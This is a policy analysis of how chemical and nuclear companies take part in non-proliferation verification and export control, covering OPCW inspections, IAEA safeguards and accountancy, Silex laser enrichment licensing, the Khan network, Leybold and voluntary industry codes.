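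The Director-General warned in March 2026 that rising travel costs, poor security and restrictions in several countries might prevent the OPCW from completing even the 210 inspections planned for the year. In its budget decision for 2026, the OPCW (2025) assigned €33.2 million of the total €82.9 million to verification and called on 32 member states to pay their overdue contributions.

Governments have declared several thousand industrial sites worldwide, so the average site is likely to go many years between inspections. From 2021 to 2025, Britain declared about 70 sites a year for unlisted organic chemicals and received 16 inspections at them in total, or about one site in 22 each year. For British Schedule 2 sites, the annual rate was about one in eight. Inspections therefore place a light burden on individual companies, but a manager who broke the rules at an organic chemicals plant would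 have a good chance of avoiding inspection in any given year.

### Challenge inspections

Routine inspections can find violations only at sites that a government has declared. Challenge inspections are meant to cover all other sites, including those of companies that have never filed a declaration.

A state requesting an inspection names the site and its concern to the Director-General and the Executive Council, a body of 41 member states. The Council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection, by a three-quarters majority, if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or outside the convention. The accused state may get as little as 12 hours' notice before the team lands. It can then negotiate over the boundary of the area to be inspected, but it must let the inspectors inside within 108 hours of their arrival in the country. Meanwhile, they can watch the exits and check vehicles leaving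 the site. Once inside, they have up to 84 hours to carry out the inspection.

No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection since the convention took effect. In March 2026, the Director-General reviewed current allegations of chemical weapons use. He described technical assistance visits to Ukraine, made at Ukraine's request, and a dialogue between governments over Sudan, but no challenge inspection. He also pointed out that his staff have no authority to act on their own initiative in a case like Sudan's.

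States may have avoided requesting challenge inspections because a request is a formal accusation. The accuser might have to reveal intelligence to justify it, and would look foolish if the inspectors found nothing. But without these requests, there is a large gap in what the OPCW inspects. In Syria, which joined the convention in 2013, the OPCW has identified 26 problems with the government's declarations since 2014 and resolved only seven of them. More than 100 locations may have been involved in the Syrian programme, and routine visits to declared companies would not have led inspectors to undeclared military sites.

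### What the industry wants to change

The International Council of Chemical Associations (ICCA), based in Brussels, represents the industry's national and regional associations at the OPCW. It has no vote, but member states invited it, an association of chemical traders and a scientific union to address their 2023 review conference (OPCW, 2023).

In its statement to that conference, the ICCA (2023) complained that the method of selecting sites sends inspectors back too often to plants with good records. It wanted the OPCW to prioritise inspections in countries that had not hosted one for a long time. The industry had made a similar proposal in 1991, to spread inspections over more countries.

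The rules give sites in different countries uneven odds of inspection. For Schedule 3 and unlisted organic chemicals combined, the annual limit for each country is three inspections plus 5 per cent of its declared sites in those categories, with a maximum of 20. A country with 20 sites can therefore receive four inspections, enough to reach one site in five, while a country with 1,000 can receive 20, enough for one in 50. Britain had 70 such sites in 2024, so its limit was six inspections, and it received six.

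However, many of the 154 members (out of 193) that had no industry inspection in 2025 have little or no industry above the convention's thresholds, so the lack of inspections there does not by itself prove that selection is unfair. The ICCA's remedy also has a drawback. A plant with a clean record could still break the rules later, and its owners would have less reason to fear being caught if they knew that inspectors were busy elsewhere.

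The association has also resisted bringing more plants into the system. In *Statement René van Sloten on behalf of Marco Mensink*, delivered for the industry at the 2018 review conference, van Sloten said that more than 3,600 industry inspections had shown the routine system to be largely effective and efficient. He argued that governments should change it only if doing so reduced complexity, time or effort. He was particularly concerned about proposals to include mixtures and "bio-based production", which he thought would add thousands of facilities.

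Bio-based production is a problem because the category for unlisted organic chemicals covers those "produced by synthesis". When diplomats wrote the rules in 1992, that usually meant chemical reactions in industrial vessels. Companies now also make organic chemicals with enzymes or modified microbes, and governments have disagreed about whether the phrase covers these methods. If it does not, two factories could sell the same product and only one would have to declare it. If it does, governments might have to declare many fermentation plants of little relevance to chemical weapons, and the OPCW would have to spread about 200 inspections a year over even more sites.

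Van Sloten reasonably argued that the OPCW's routine inspections check only what governments declare, so a plant wrongly missing from those declarations deserves more attention than one already listed. For the same reason, finding such plants is mainly a job for National Authorities.

The same reluctance applies to chemical safety and security, which includes preventing accidents and keeping dangerous materials from thieves and terrorists. By van Sloten's test, the industry would oppose new OPCW duties or inspections in this field unless they replaced something more burdensome. Companies already have their own voluntary programme, Responsible Care. Experts at a workshop described by the OPCW (2017) compared such schemes with mandatory laws and found a very broad range of both. The OPCW has mostly provided training and advice in this area, including 37 courses and events for more than 700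 participants in 2025.

### The 2026 know-your-customer guidelines

In November 2026, at the annual conference of member states, the OPCW also launched guidelines to help companies find out who is buying their chemicals and why. The guidelines offer practical tools for assessing risks and spotting suspicious transactions, according to Indian Chemical News' *OPCW launches KYC guidelines to prevent diversion of chemicals for illicit use* (2026). They address a danger that plant inspections can easily miss, since a company can make a chemical lawfully, declare it correctly and then sell it to a front for a weapons programme. Online trade and complicated supply chains have made such sales harder to detect.

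Companies had some part in preparing the guidelines. The OPCW's *Strengthening chemical security* (2025) describes a workshop in Nairobi in February 2025 where experts and people from the industry agreed on a draft. A wider group of experts nominated by member states reviewed it online that December. The guidelines are meant for countries with limited resources and for small and medium-sized companies, which are less likely than multinationals to have staff who specialise in checking buyers.

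The guidelines are titled "indicative" and are not binding, so a company that ignores them breaks no international rule. But the convention requires every member state to take the measures needed to keep toxic chemicals out of weapons, so a government could make customer checks compulsory under its own law. Some governments have not yet passed even the basic legislation. In March 2026, the OPCW (2026) counted 131 member states that had reported laws covering all the initial measures the convention requires and 36 with laws covering only some of them. The other 26 had either sent no information or reported that they had not adopted any.

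## Nuclear safeguards: companies inspected but seldom consulted

Companies had been making chemicals for well over a century when diplomats asked for their help with a treaty. The nuclear industry, by contrast, began with governments, which built the first reactors and enrichment plants to make bombs. They were arguing about how to control the technology before any company had sold electricity from it. Companies later joined the safeguards system mainly as plant operators, who keep records and let inspectors in under agreements that governments have negotiated.

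### A technology that began with the state

The United States started the Manhattan Project, its wartime bomb programme, in 1942. Within two years it had become the first country to run a reactor, separate plutonium from spent fuel and enrich uranium. Acton's *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology* therefore describes nuclear technology as a military technology that also has peaceful uses. Companies such as DuPont built and ran some of the wartime plants as contractors, but the government owned the plants.

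The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 (the McMahon Act) carried this arrangement into peacetime. It gave a new federal commission a monopoly over nuclear material and the plants that produced it. It also stopped the United States from sharing the technology with other countries, even Britain, its wartime partner.

In the same year, American officials considered taking the most dangerous nuclear work out of national hands. The Acheson-Lilienthal report of March 1946 proposed that an international organisation carry out all sensitive nuclear activities itself, and rejected any agreement that relied only on "inspection and similar police-like methods". Three of the five people who wrote it were business executives, from Monsanto, General Electric and a telephone company, so the plan drew on some industrial advice. It would still have left private firms only the less dangerous work.

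The United States put a version of this proposal, the Baruch Plan, to the United Nations that June, but it failed amid Soviet opposition. Acton argues that the Acheson-Lilienthal Report considered whether inspectors could prevent a government from cheating but overlooked whether the risk of exposure might deter it. The IAEA's safeguards now depend on this kind of deterrence, and people often compare them to a burglar alarm rather than a lock.

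President Eisenhower changed course in 1953 by offering to share nuclear technology with other countries and proposing what became the IAEA. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 then let American companies own and operate reactors under licence, and allowed exports under certain conditions. The government remained closely involved. It kept legal ownership of reactor fuel until 1964, and its programme to power submarines produced the main American reactor design. More recently, Britain has guaranteed the price of electricity from new reactors, and the United States has offered loan guarantees to the companies that build them.

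This history helps explain why nuclear companies have had so little separate voice. Because governments own so much of the industry, Acton suggests treating nuclear policy debates in many countries as debates within the government, with industrial interests as one factor. A state-owned reactor builder in France or Russia has little need for its own seat at the IAEA because its government already has one. Many American operators were private, but the NPT did not require safeguards at their plants, so they had less reason to fight over the terms.

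The NPT was also a bargain that only governments could make, since it included a commitment to work towards disarmament. The chemical treaty needed companies' knowledge of thousands of ordinary factories, whereas the NPT's negotiators in 1968 were dealing with a small number of large plants that governments had built, paid for or licensed.

### What operators do for the inspectors

The IAEA makes its agreements with states, but most of the figures it checks come from operators. *Enhancing National Safeguards Infrastructure to Support the Introduction of Nuclear Power*, an IAEA guide for countries planning their first reactor, broadly divides the work as follows: the government passes the necessary laws, the national regulator reports to the IAEA, and the plant's owner or operator measures the nuclear material, keeps the accounting records and gives inspectors access.

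An operator usually divides its site into zones and measures the nuclear material that moves between them. Staff weigh and sample material when it arrives and leaves, and record each movement. About once a year they take stock of all the material on the site. Inspectors then compare the accounts with shipping papers, count or weigh some of the items, and send samples to a laboratory. They cannot check everything, so they can offer only statistical confidence that nothing is missing.

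In the European Union, operators also answer to Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, whose treaty took effect in 1958. Its officials deal directly with operators rather than with governments (Ozga 2001, *The Principles of Nuclear Control*). Regulations adopted in 1959 and 1960 required operators to declare the basic technical features of their plants, account for their material, report stocks and movements, and open their full operating records on demand. This direct contact did not give companies more say over the rules. Euratom sets the detailed arrangements for each plant without negotiation, whereas the IAEA negotiates its arrangements with the state. If an operator breaks the rules, Euratom can withdraw the operator's nuclear material or take over running the plant.

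Inspectors in both systems need some idea of how much missing material would matter. The IAEA uses a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb, and sets it at 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Some experts think even an inexperienced weapons programme could make one with less.

The IAEA guide estimates that an ordinary large power reactor has about 97 significant quantities in its core and 65 in its store of fresh fuel, and discharges another 36 in spent fuel every 18 months. Most of this is low-enriched uranium, which a state would have to enrich further before using it in a weapon. Inspectors can also check it fairly easily, because the fuel comes in sealed assemblies that they can count and identify by serial number.

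### Material accountancy and its margin of error

Some plants handle uranium or plutonium as a powder, liquid or gas, so inspectors have no sealed assemblies to count. They rely instead on material accountancy. This works because, outside a reactor, the amount of each isotope stays the same, apart from slow and predictable decay. Whatever enters the plant must either leave it or still be there. Over any period, the amount unaccounted for is:

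**opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock**

Suppose a reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from spent fuel, starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg, ships 7,900 kg and ends the year with 560 kg. That leaves 500 + 8,000 − 7,900 − 560 = 40 kg unaccounted for, or five significant quantities.

However, if the plant can measure the 8 tonnes it handles only to within 1 per cent, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. The missing 40 kg might have gone to a weapons programme, it might be stuck inside the pipes, or it might be a measuring error. The books could also balance after someone had removed 40 kg, if measuring errors happened to offset the loss.

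The figures look worse if 80 kg is a standard deviation, the usual statistical measure of spread, rather than an outer limit. To keep false alarms down to 5 per cent, inspectors would have to ignore any shortfall below about 130 kg (1.65 standard deviations). They would then have a 95 per cent chance of detecting a real loss only if it reached about 260 kg (3.3 standard deviations), or some 33 significant quantities. This simplified example shows why accounts alone cannot establish that no material has been diverted from a large plant.

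Drawing up the balance more often can narrow the gap. The plant in the example handles about 667 kg a month, and 1 per cent of that is less than 7 kg, which is below the IAEA's threshold of 8 kg. But someone who took 3 kg a month would have 36 kg by the end of the year without the loss standing out in any one month. A badly calibrated scale would also repeat its error in every balance. The operator would have to take more measurements and possibly interrupt production more often.

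Inspectors do not have to measure a container's contents again if its seal is intact and a camera has recorded nobody near it. They can also monitor flows and liquid levels inside the plant, so that anyone diverting material would have to defeat several instruments as well as falsify the accounts. The operator has to provide space, power and lighting for the equipment, leave the seals alone and share some production data that it might prefer to keep private. Inspectors also compare the plant with its drawings, ideally during construction, while the pipes are still visible.

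All these methods apply to plants that a state has declared. The discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme in 1991, after the Gulf War, showed the weakness of concentrating on declared material. The IAEA's board responded in 1997 by approving a model for an additional protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access. A state with a protocol must report some activities that involve no nuclear material, such as certain research and the manufacture of centrifuge parts. It must also admit inspectors to places outside its declared nuclear facilities, usually at 24 hours' notice, so safeguards can extend to an engineering firm that has never handled uranium.

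Operators have complained about these demands, but Acton doubts that their opposition is a major barrier to stronger safeguards. Brazil's centrifuge operators oppose the additional protocol, and diplomats from Canada, Germany and Japan, which have large nuclear industries, often complain about cost and unfair burdens. But safeguards cost little compared with nuclear safety, and many operators know that a serious incident anywhere would damage the whole industry. The countries with nuclear weapons, where some of the largest operators are based, also have few plants under IAEA safeguards. In 2016 the agency applied them at only one American facility, a government storage vault. Reactor vendors have more influence than operators, mostly over export rules.

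### Silex and the seven-page assessment

The history of Silex, a uranium enrichment process, shows how a company can end up making the only detailed study of a proliferation risk, the risk that a technology will help more states get nuclear weapons. Silex uses a finely tuned laser that acts on uranium-235 slightly more than on the heavier uranium-238, so that equipment can separate the two. The Australian company Silex Systems developed the process and partnered with the United States Enrichment Corporation, a former government enterprise. By 1999 the corporation had abandoned the American government's laser programme, which had cost more than $2 billion over 27 years. In 2003 it gave up on Silex too.

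General Electric, which took over the rights in 2006, merged its nuclear business with Hitachi's in 2007. In 2009 the joint company applied to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian nuclear plants in the United States, for a license to build a commercial plant in Wilmington, North Carolina. The company stood to make large profits if the process proved cheaper than centrifuges. But it had advertised that a laser plant would be smaller and use less energy than a centrifuge plant, and these features might also make a secret plant harder to find. Commercial success could encourage other countries to develop laser enrichment themselves.

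No part of the US government weighed these risks against the benefits. The NRC considered only whether the company could protect classified information. It regarded wider questions about proliferation as a matter for the executive branch, which did not take them up. The government had earlier assessed the transfer of Silex from Australia to the United States, as the law required, but that study did not cover the effects of commercialising it. A few members of Congress took an interest but did not persuade Congress to act.

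The company did commission an assessment in 2010, but it was never released, according to *Closely Held Report Discounts Proliferation Risk of Lasers for Making Nuclear Fuel* (Grossman, 2012). Acton writes that it was reportedly seven pages long, including three pages of author biographies. In Laser Focus World's *Laser-based uranium enrichment plant sparks controversy*, a company spokesman said that an external panel had written it and had found laser enrichment no riskier than other methods. That conclusion may have been right, but outsiders could not check a secret document, and the remaining four pages were very little space for a question that depends on classified engineering and the intentions of foreign governments.

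In November 2010 the American Physical Society petitioned the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to require a proliferation assessment from every company seeking a licence for an enrichment or reprocessing plant. Nearly 2,400 people wrote in support, according to the society's *APS Disappointed in NRC Rejection of Petition Urging Barriers to Proliferation* (2013). Supporters, including POGO, a Washington watchdog group, complained that companies could commercialise a nuclear technology without ever formally pausing to consider the risk of proliferation. The Congressional Research Service concluded in March 2012 that the NRC could reasonably claim the authority to demand such assessments.

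The NRC licensed the Wilmington plant on 25 September 2012, before it had decided on the petition. It rejected the petition in a formal notice, *Nuclear Proliferation Assessment in Licensing Process for Enrichment or Reprocessing Facilities* (2013). The NRC argued that the petitioners had not shown that applicants had any particular insight into proliferation, or the intelligence resources to prepare a meaningful study. This was a sensible objection to leaving the assessment entirely to companies, but a weaker reason for the government to do nothing. The NRC acknowledged that new technologies might pose a risk, but said it was up to Congress or the president to consider it.

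The commissioners did tell their staff to review the rules periodically in light of new proliferation challenges. The instruction (Bavol, 2013, *Staff Requirements*) referred to plants using technologies the NRC had not previously licensed. Read literally, it did not cover Silex, which the NRC had licensed eight months earlier.

### A second licence in 2026

General Electric and Hitachi never built the Wilmington plant. *SILEX*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, attributes this to low uranium prices. Silex Systems now owns 51 per cent of the project company, Global Laser Enrichment, and the Canadian uranium producer Cameco owns the rest. Global Laser Enrichment has moved its plans to Paducah, Kentucky, where the US government stores depleted uranium left over from decades of enrichment. Under a 2016 agreement with the Department of Energy, it would recover the remaining uranium-235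 from this waste.

The company finished a large-scale demonstration in 2025 and applied for a new licence that June. Members of the public raised non-proliferation and IAEA safeguards during the environmental review. NRC's *Environmental Impact Statement for the Global Laser Enrichment, LLC License Application* (2026), published as a draft in March, lists both as outside its scope. The 2013 decision had already ruled out the more obvious place to consider them, an assessment as part of the licence application.

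The NRC has approved the Paducah plant after a 16-month review, half the time its past reviews of commercial enrichment plants took. According to World Nuclear News' *NRC issues licence for world's first commercial laser enrichment plant* (2026), the licence allows up to 6 million units of enrichment work a year and uranium enriched to as much as 8 per cent. American power stations use about 13 million units a year and domestic plants supply less than 5 million, so the plant could more than double the country's output. The company expects to begin operating in 2030 but has yet to make a final investment decision.

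The government's interest in the project is much stronger than it was in 2012, because the United States imports more than 70 per cent of its enriched uranium. Worries about secret plants also remain. *The Double-Edged Sword of Laser Enrichment*, published by NTI, a non-profit group that works on nuclear and biological threats, cites a 2016 estimate that a laser plant smaller than a basketball court could produce about 30 kg of weapons-grade uranium a year. Such a plant would fit inside an ordinary warehouse, and many of its parts are also used in medicine and manufacturing. NTI adds that a secret laser programme would still require rare expertise and powerful lasers that many states would struggle to obtain.

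CSIS recommends a comprehensive public assessment of these risks, since much of the current debate relies on studies of older laser experiments. It also wants developers to share design information early and accept frequent IAEA inspections. CSIS made these recommendations after the 2025 demonstration, nearly twenty years after General Electric bought the rights.

### Whose job is non-proliferation?

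Many people in the nuclear industry have treated non-proliferation as a task for governments, and they have a reasonable case. States sign the treaties, and their intelligence services know far more than a utility does about who is trying to build a bomb. A company assessing its own product also has a conflict of interest. Ian Hore-Lacy, who worked for the industry's World Nuclear Association, went further and questioned whether new enrichment plants in countries such as Australia and Canada would weaken the non-proliferation system at all.

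Perkovich and Acton (2010), in *Nuclear Industry and Strengthened Safeguards*, disagree with him. They argue that the industry cannot separate its business from proliferation, because a nuclear crisis would damage public trust in nuclear power even if no power reactor had contributed to it. Governments would then tighten trade rules, and developing countries that lost access to technology might cooperate less on safeguards. They also point out that a friendly government can change its intentions, and that approving an enrichment plant in one country makes it harder to refuse the next. They therefore want companies to help improve safeguards.

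A public inquiry in Britain shows how hard it is to judge such risks. In 1977 a judge examined plans for a large reprocessing plant, later called THORP, and heard extensive evidence about proliferation. He concluded that the plant would help prevent it, because foreign customers could send their spent fuel to Britain instead of building plants of their own. Japan, the most important customer, still built its own plant, as it had always said it would.

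The two views can be reconciled. In the Silex case, the company understood the process and the government had the intelligence, but neither was required to combine them. A government could make the judgement itself after requiring the company to supply the technical facts. Acton similarly recommends that governments set up formal procedures to assess how new nuclear technologies might affect proliferation. He cites a precedent in radiation safety, where European Union states must justify any new type of practice that exposes people to radiation before they first approve it. When he surveyed the field in 2016, he knew of no state with an equivalent procedure for proliferation.

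### Designing safeguards into new reactors

Companies have been more willing to share the work of safeguards when it saves them money. The IAEA once expected design information only about six months before nuclear material arrived at a new plant, when most of the concrete was already in place. Since 1992 it has asked states to provide this information as soon as they decide to build. The agency now promotes safeguards by design to reactor companies, an approach that starts even earlier.

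New types of reactor make this more urgent. Some advanced designs use liquid fuel that circulates through the reactor, so inspectors cannot simply count sealed assemblies. They face some of the same measurement problems as at a reprocessing plant, with the added difficulty that the reactor is changing one isotope into another. Jo Anna Bredenkamp of the American reactor company Westinghouse says in Picot's *Safeguarding a changing nuclear landscape* that transportable microreactors have little room for extra wiring or sensors once they are built.

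Bredenkamp also gave a commercial reason for starting early. More countries want nuclear power, and Westinghouse has found it must answer potential customers' questions about safeguards from the start of the bidding. This gives an American company a reason to design for IAEA inspectors even though the NPT does not require inspections at reactors in the United States. Sama Bilbao y León, head of the World Nuclear Association, said the industry supports safeguards but the average employee knows little about them.

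The IAEA holds workshops on the subject for companies and regulators, and Madden says its guidance covers the whole life of a plant, from planning to decommissioning. Reactor designers can offer practical advice similar to what chemical companies gave in Geneva while diplomats were still negotiating the treaty, but the designers are working within rules that governments settled long ago.

Laser enrichment would be a good candidate for the same approach, because the Paducah plant is still mostly at the planning stage and the IAEA has called its experience with the technology "very limited". The agency had little experience because no declared laser plant was operating under safeguards, according to The National Interest's *Is America About to Launch a New Wave of Nuclear Proliferation?* The United States could have let inspectors gain some at Global Laser Enrichment's test facility in Wilmington,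 but it left the laser areas there off the list of American sites that the IAEA may choose to inspect.

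## Nuclear suppliers and the limits of voluntary rules

IAEA inspectors account for nuclear material and visit the plants that handle it. A country that wants to enrich uranium also needs pumps, valves, sensors and machine tools, and most companies that make these have few nuclear customers. Before 1991, governments concentrated on equipment designed specifically for nuclear use. Then inspectors discovered that Iraq had built up a fairly advanced weapons programme by importing dual-use goods. The Nuclear Suppliers Group added a list of such goods to its controls. *Building a Corporate Nonproliferation Ethic* (Albright and Gray, 1993) gives the number of items on the list as 65.

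The United States alone probably has thousands of companies making sensitive dual-use goods, in industries from steel to precision electronics. Hund and Weise (2016) give this estimate in *Engaging Industry in Supporting Self Regulation*, a report by the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), which works for the US Department of Energy. They also found that manufacturers generally know about the export restrictions on their products but often do not think of themselves as part of a nuclear supply chain.

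### The Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, set up a network in the late 1970s and early 1980s to buy enrichment technology abroad. The network later supplied other countries, including Iran and Libya. *Nuclear Proliferation*, a 2009 journal article by Masters, lists suppliers in Malaysia, Singapore, Turkey, South Africa, Switzerland, South Korea, Dubai, Germany and the United Kingdom. Some apparently knew what their products were for, while others had been misled about the buyer. Some of the sales were legal at the time.

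Libya ordered 10,000 centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, which required about a million parts. Workshops in several countries each made some of the parts. According to Dawn's *Khan network supplied N parts made in Europe, Southeast Asia*, they typically sent them to Dubai with a false end-user certificate, the document that names the final customer. Someone there repackaged the goods for Libya. An official who checked only the paperwork would have seen an ordinary sale to a trading company.

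The best-known supplier was a Malaysian engineering firm, Scomi Precision Engineering (SCOPE). It made more than 25,000 parts for a Dubai company, Gulf Technical Industries, according to police findings reported in Fox News' *Police*. In late 2003, American and British intelligence services told Malaysia that centrifuge parts from a local company had been found on a ship bound for Libya. Dawn reported that SCOPE admitted making the parts but said it did not know their destination and believed they were for the oil and gas industry.

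Malaysia and South Africa had both failed to implement nuclear export controls adequately, according to *Multilateral Nuclear Export Controls After the A.Q. Khan Network* (Blackford, 2005). Better laws in those two countries would not have been enough to stop the Khan network because, as Albright and Hinderstein (2005) point out, it also recruited suppliers in states belonging to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members had agreed to control this trade.

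Voluntary rules can help companies guard against deceptive buyers through better information and more careful checks, but governments still need intelligence and criminal law to stop willing suppliers. Perkovich (2006), commenting on a journalist's interviews with some of the network's technology providers, thought their main motive was greed.

### Leybold after Iraq

The German company Leybold makes vacuum pumps and furnaces. In the 1970s and 1980s it sold equipment to nuclear programmes outside international safeguards in Iraq, Pakistan and South Africa. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors linked two of its welding machines to Iraq's centrifuge programme. They suspected at first that Leybold had known what the machines were for, but later called the company's denial plausible.

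Accounts differ on how innocent Leybold was. Olson, Finlay and Mufti (2013), in the Stimson Center report *A Go-to-Market Strategy*, write that the company supplied vacuum pumps to Iraq innocently and that no control list covered them at the time. Albright (2002), in *Creation of Leybold's Internal Compliance System*, cites an Iraqi official's trip report as evidence that Leybold staff discussed selling Iraq a foundry they knew it wanted for nuclear weapons. Iraq did not buy the foundry, and investigations in Germany and the United States led to no successful prosecutions.

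Leybold brought in new management in October 1990 and dismissed some staff. In 1991 it opened an export control office, and in March 1992 its board published a charter that put non-proliferation ahead of commercial interests. The company promised to refuse even a legal sale if it had reason to believe the goods would go into a nuclear weapons programme in a country of concern.

This was an early and unusually strict internal compliance programme, meaning the staff, checks and records a company uses to control its exports. Sales staff had to answer 26 questions about the customer and the intended use. The shipping department could not release a product, even to a customer in Germany, without the export control office's signature. By 1993 the office had handled about 3,500 cases and turned down many orders. It once refused an order from India, then refused the same request when it came from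 a trading company in Bangkok and later from a firm in Moscow.

Some refusals were costly. In 1992 Leybold declined to supply an Israeli nuclear research centre with spare parts for about 100 pumps it had sold there over 20 years, although German law allowed the sale. It also refused to start up a furnace it had sold to India's atomic energy department, and had to pay a substantial penalty. Albright estimates the total loss of business at tens of millions of Deutschmarks. These refusals are much better evidence than the charter that the company changed its conduct.

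Leybold's reforms went further than the law required, but they are weaker evidence that companies will reform without pressure. Leybold had already lost business in Japan and the United States because of bad publicity, and American officials had advised it against the Indian job. After a series of scandals, Germany had also tightened its export law and now required each company to name a senior executive personally accountable for illegal exports.

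The new office was still operating 16 years after it opened, when a Leybold export control executive explained its work to a conference, according to the specialist blog Arms Control Wonk (2007). An unnamed European vacuum manufacturer also had an export control office, which noticed a suspicious pattern of enquiries from trading companies in Pakistan and Dubai in late 2006 and did not respond to them, according to *Detecting the Barrage Approach to Illicit Procurement* (Albright, Brannan and Scheel, 2009).

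Even a determined company needs government help. Leybold found that neither Germany nor the United States had a central database of front companies, and that much of what officials knew about buyers was classified.

### Resolution 1540 and the Wiesbaden process

The UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 in 2004, soon after the Khan network was exposed. The resolution requires states to pass laws on weapons-related goods and calls on them to find ways to work with industry and inform companies of their obligations. Its text does not explicitly mention dual-use goods, but the committee that oversees it said in 2006 that the phrase "related materials" covers items on international and national control lists. Masters questions whether the committee has the authority to define the resolution's terms.

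The resolution applies to companies only through national law, which leaves gaps where that law is weak. Masters considers more radical changes to international law that would close these gaps, but thinks governments are unlikely to accept them.

Germany has hosted industry conferences on the resolution, known as the Wiesbaden process, since 2012. At the November 2015 conference, which Hund attended, companies described practical problems, such as what to do after buying a firm with a different attitude to compliance. One participant said that electronic transfers were often harder to manage than shipments of goods, partly because of where servers are located. Another wanted more predictable regulation.

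A group called the Botticelli Project presented its own guide to internal compliance, including ten "commandments". PNNL researchers thought some of these went too far to win government support. The conferences let companies compare methods and raise complaints with officials, but include no check on whether anyone follows the advice.

National governments have given companies more concrete reasons to adopt compliance programmes. American regulators can reduce the penalty for an accidental violation if the exporter has an effective programme. Japan's trade ministry publishes the names of companies that have set up programmes, audited themselves and registered with the ministry. The list had 607 companies in April 2016.

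### Studies of self-regulation

PNNL began studying self-regulation after the Khan affair, hoping that nuclear and dual-use companies would do more than the law required. PNNL's *Industry Self-Regulation as a Means To Promote Nonproliferation* (Hund and Elkhamri 2005) compared schemes in the diamond, fertiliser, cement and chemical industries. All four industries had already adopted a scheme, so the comparison could not show how often attempts to start one fail.

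Public alarm prompted most of the schemes. Chemical companies created Responsible Care after the Bhopal disaster in India, and American fertiliser companies tightened their sales rules after bombers used ammonium nitrate. The diamond industry acted after an outcry over reports that rebel groups were funding wars with diamonds. Governments enforce the resulting certification system, so it is only partly self-regulation.

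Hund and Elkhamri also cite a University of Georgia survey of 120 leading American exporters of weapons and dual-use goods. Nearly 54 per cent had reported their own violations to the government, but this figure is difficult to interpret because a company with a good compliance office may find and report more of its mistakes. Nearly 27 per cent had received a warning letter, and more than 81 per cent said that lack of knowledge was an important cause of violations. The companies scored 76 out of 100 on an index of good practice. These large exporters probably had higher standards than most, so other exporters may comply less well.

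The studies identify several incentives for companies to join a voluntary scheme:

- They could share training and good practice, which might lower their costs.
- Governments might process exports to approved customers faster.
- Better compliance would reduce the risk of fines and of delays in the supply chain.
- A good reputation could attract customers, lenders and insurers.
- Voluntary action might head off stricter regulation.

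Hund and Elkhamri list "deflecting monitoring and enforcement" among chemical companies' gains from Responsible Care. The public does not necessarily benefit from this, because it serves non-proliferation only if the voluntary rules work at least as well as the government controls they displace.

Hund and Weise suggest putting pressure on small manufacturers through the companies they depend on. Large customers such as Boeing or General Electric could prefer suppliers with strong compliance programmes, and banks and insurers could examine those programmes before offering loans or insurance. This is a sensible way to reach thousands of firms that officials cannot visit. But the evidence that it would be profitable is weak, because it comes largely from interviews, many of them anonymous. They acknowledge that one supplier's improved efficiency proves little and that the benefits to lenders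 and insurers need more research.

The legal and reputational risks are easier to document. In 2015 a subsidiary of the oil services company Schlumberger pleaded guilty to violating sanctions on Iran and was fined more than $230 million. In 1987, after a Toshiba subsidiary illegally transferred sensitive technology to the Soviet Union, members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio on the steps of the Capitol. The parent company, which was apparently unaware of the transfer, ran an expensive advertising campaign to apologise.

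*Self-Regulation to Promote Nonproliferation* (Hund and Seward, 2011) drew on interviews with dual-use companies to explain why so few had gone further. Companies worried that sharing information about suspicious orders would expose trade secrets or break competition law. They also feared that the government would blame them if they reported an illicit request. Hund and Seward proposed an independent body that would circulate such requests anonymously, so that a buyer turned away by one manufacturer could not simply try another. But there was no obvious organisation to run it. At the World Nuclear Association's 2005 conference, members had told Hund that non-proliferation was outside the association's mission. By 2011 the momentum from the Khan affair had slowed.

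A contractor for PNNL later searched the websites of 254 Japanese companies that it presumed had compliance programmes. Only 31, or 12 per cent, made clear and specific public statements about their export control work. The search measured what companies said publicly, so it cannot show whether those 31 screened their customers better than the others.

### The reactor vendors' Principles of Conduct

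The most ambitious voluntary code in the nuclear industry covers companies that export whole power plants. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, brought them together in October 2008. Eleven companies from France, Canada, Russia, China, South Korea, Japan and the United States drafted the code with outside experts, including a former head of IAEA safeguards. A competition lawyer attended all the companies' meetings. The companies had largely finished the code by late 2010 but delayed publication until September 2011 because of the Fukushima accident, according to Japan Atomic Industrial Forum's *About NuPoC* (2020).

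China National Nuclear Corporation and South Korea's Doosan helped to draft the Principles but do not appear among the companies that adopted them. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Nuclear Power Plant Exporters' Principles of Conduct* lists 12 adopters as of 2016, including subsidiaries and joint ventures. They included Westinghouse, AREVA of France, the Korea Electric Power Company and Russia's Rusatom Overseas.

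Non-proliferation is the fifth of six principles, alongside safety, security, environmental protection, compensation for accidents and ethics. Under this principle, vendors should take IAEA safeguards into account in their designs and seek a customer's commitment to keep proper accounts of its nuclear material. A vendor with serious concerns about how a customer is using its equipment should tell its own government and, where appropriate, other vendors. If the customer's country tests a nuclear device or announces that it is leaving the NPT, the vendor should consult its own government and follow its instructions.

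The code is much less demanding on proliferation than on other subjects. Before signing a contract, a vendor is supposed to judge for itself whether the customer's country has adequate arrangements for safety, security, nuclear waste and accident compensation. The fifth principle requires no such judgement about proliferation and relies on the vendor's government and its export laws. Leybold's charter, by contrast, told staff to refuse some sales that the government had approved.

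The Principles set no penalty for companies that break them. *Nuclear Power Plant Exporters' Principles of Conduct* (2013), AREVA's copy of the text for its suppliers, states that they "create no legal duty". Each vendor applies them through its own procedures. At first the vendors met about twice a year to review progress, according to a 2013 note by Hitachi-GE, Toshiba and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries. According to a Japan Atomic Energy Agency analysis, little of the content was new, and the greater value was that leading competitors had accepted common rules, which could make competition fairer.

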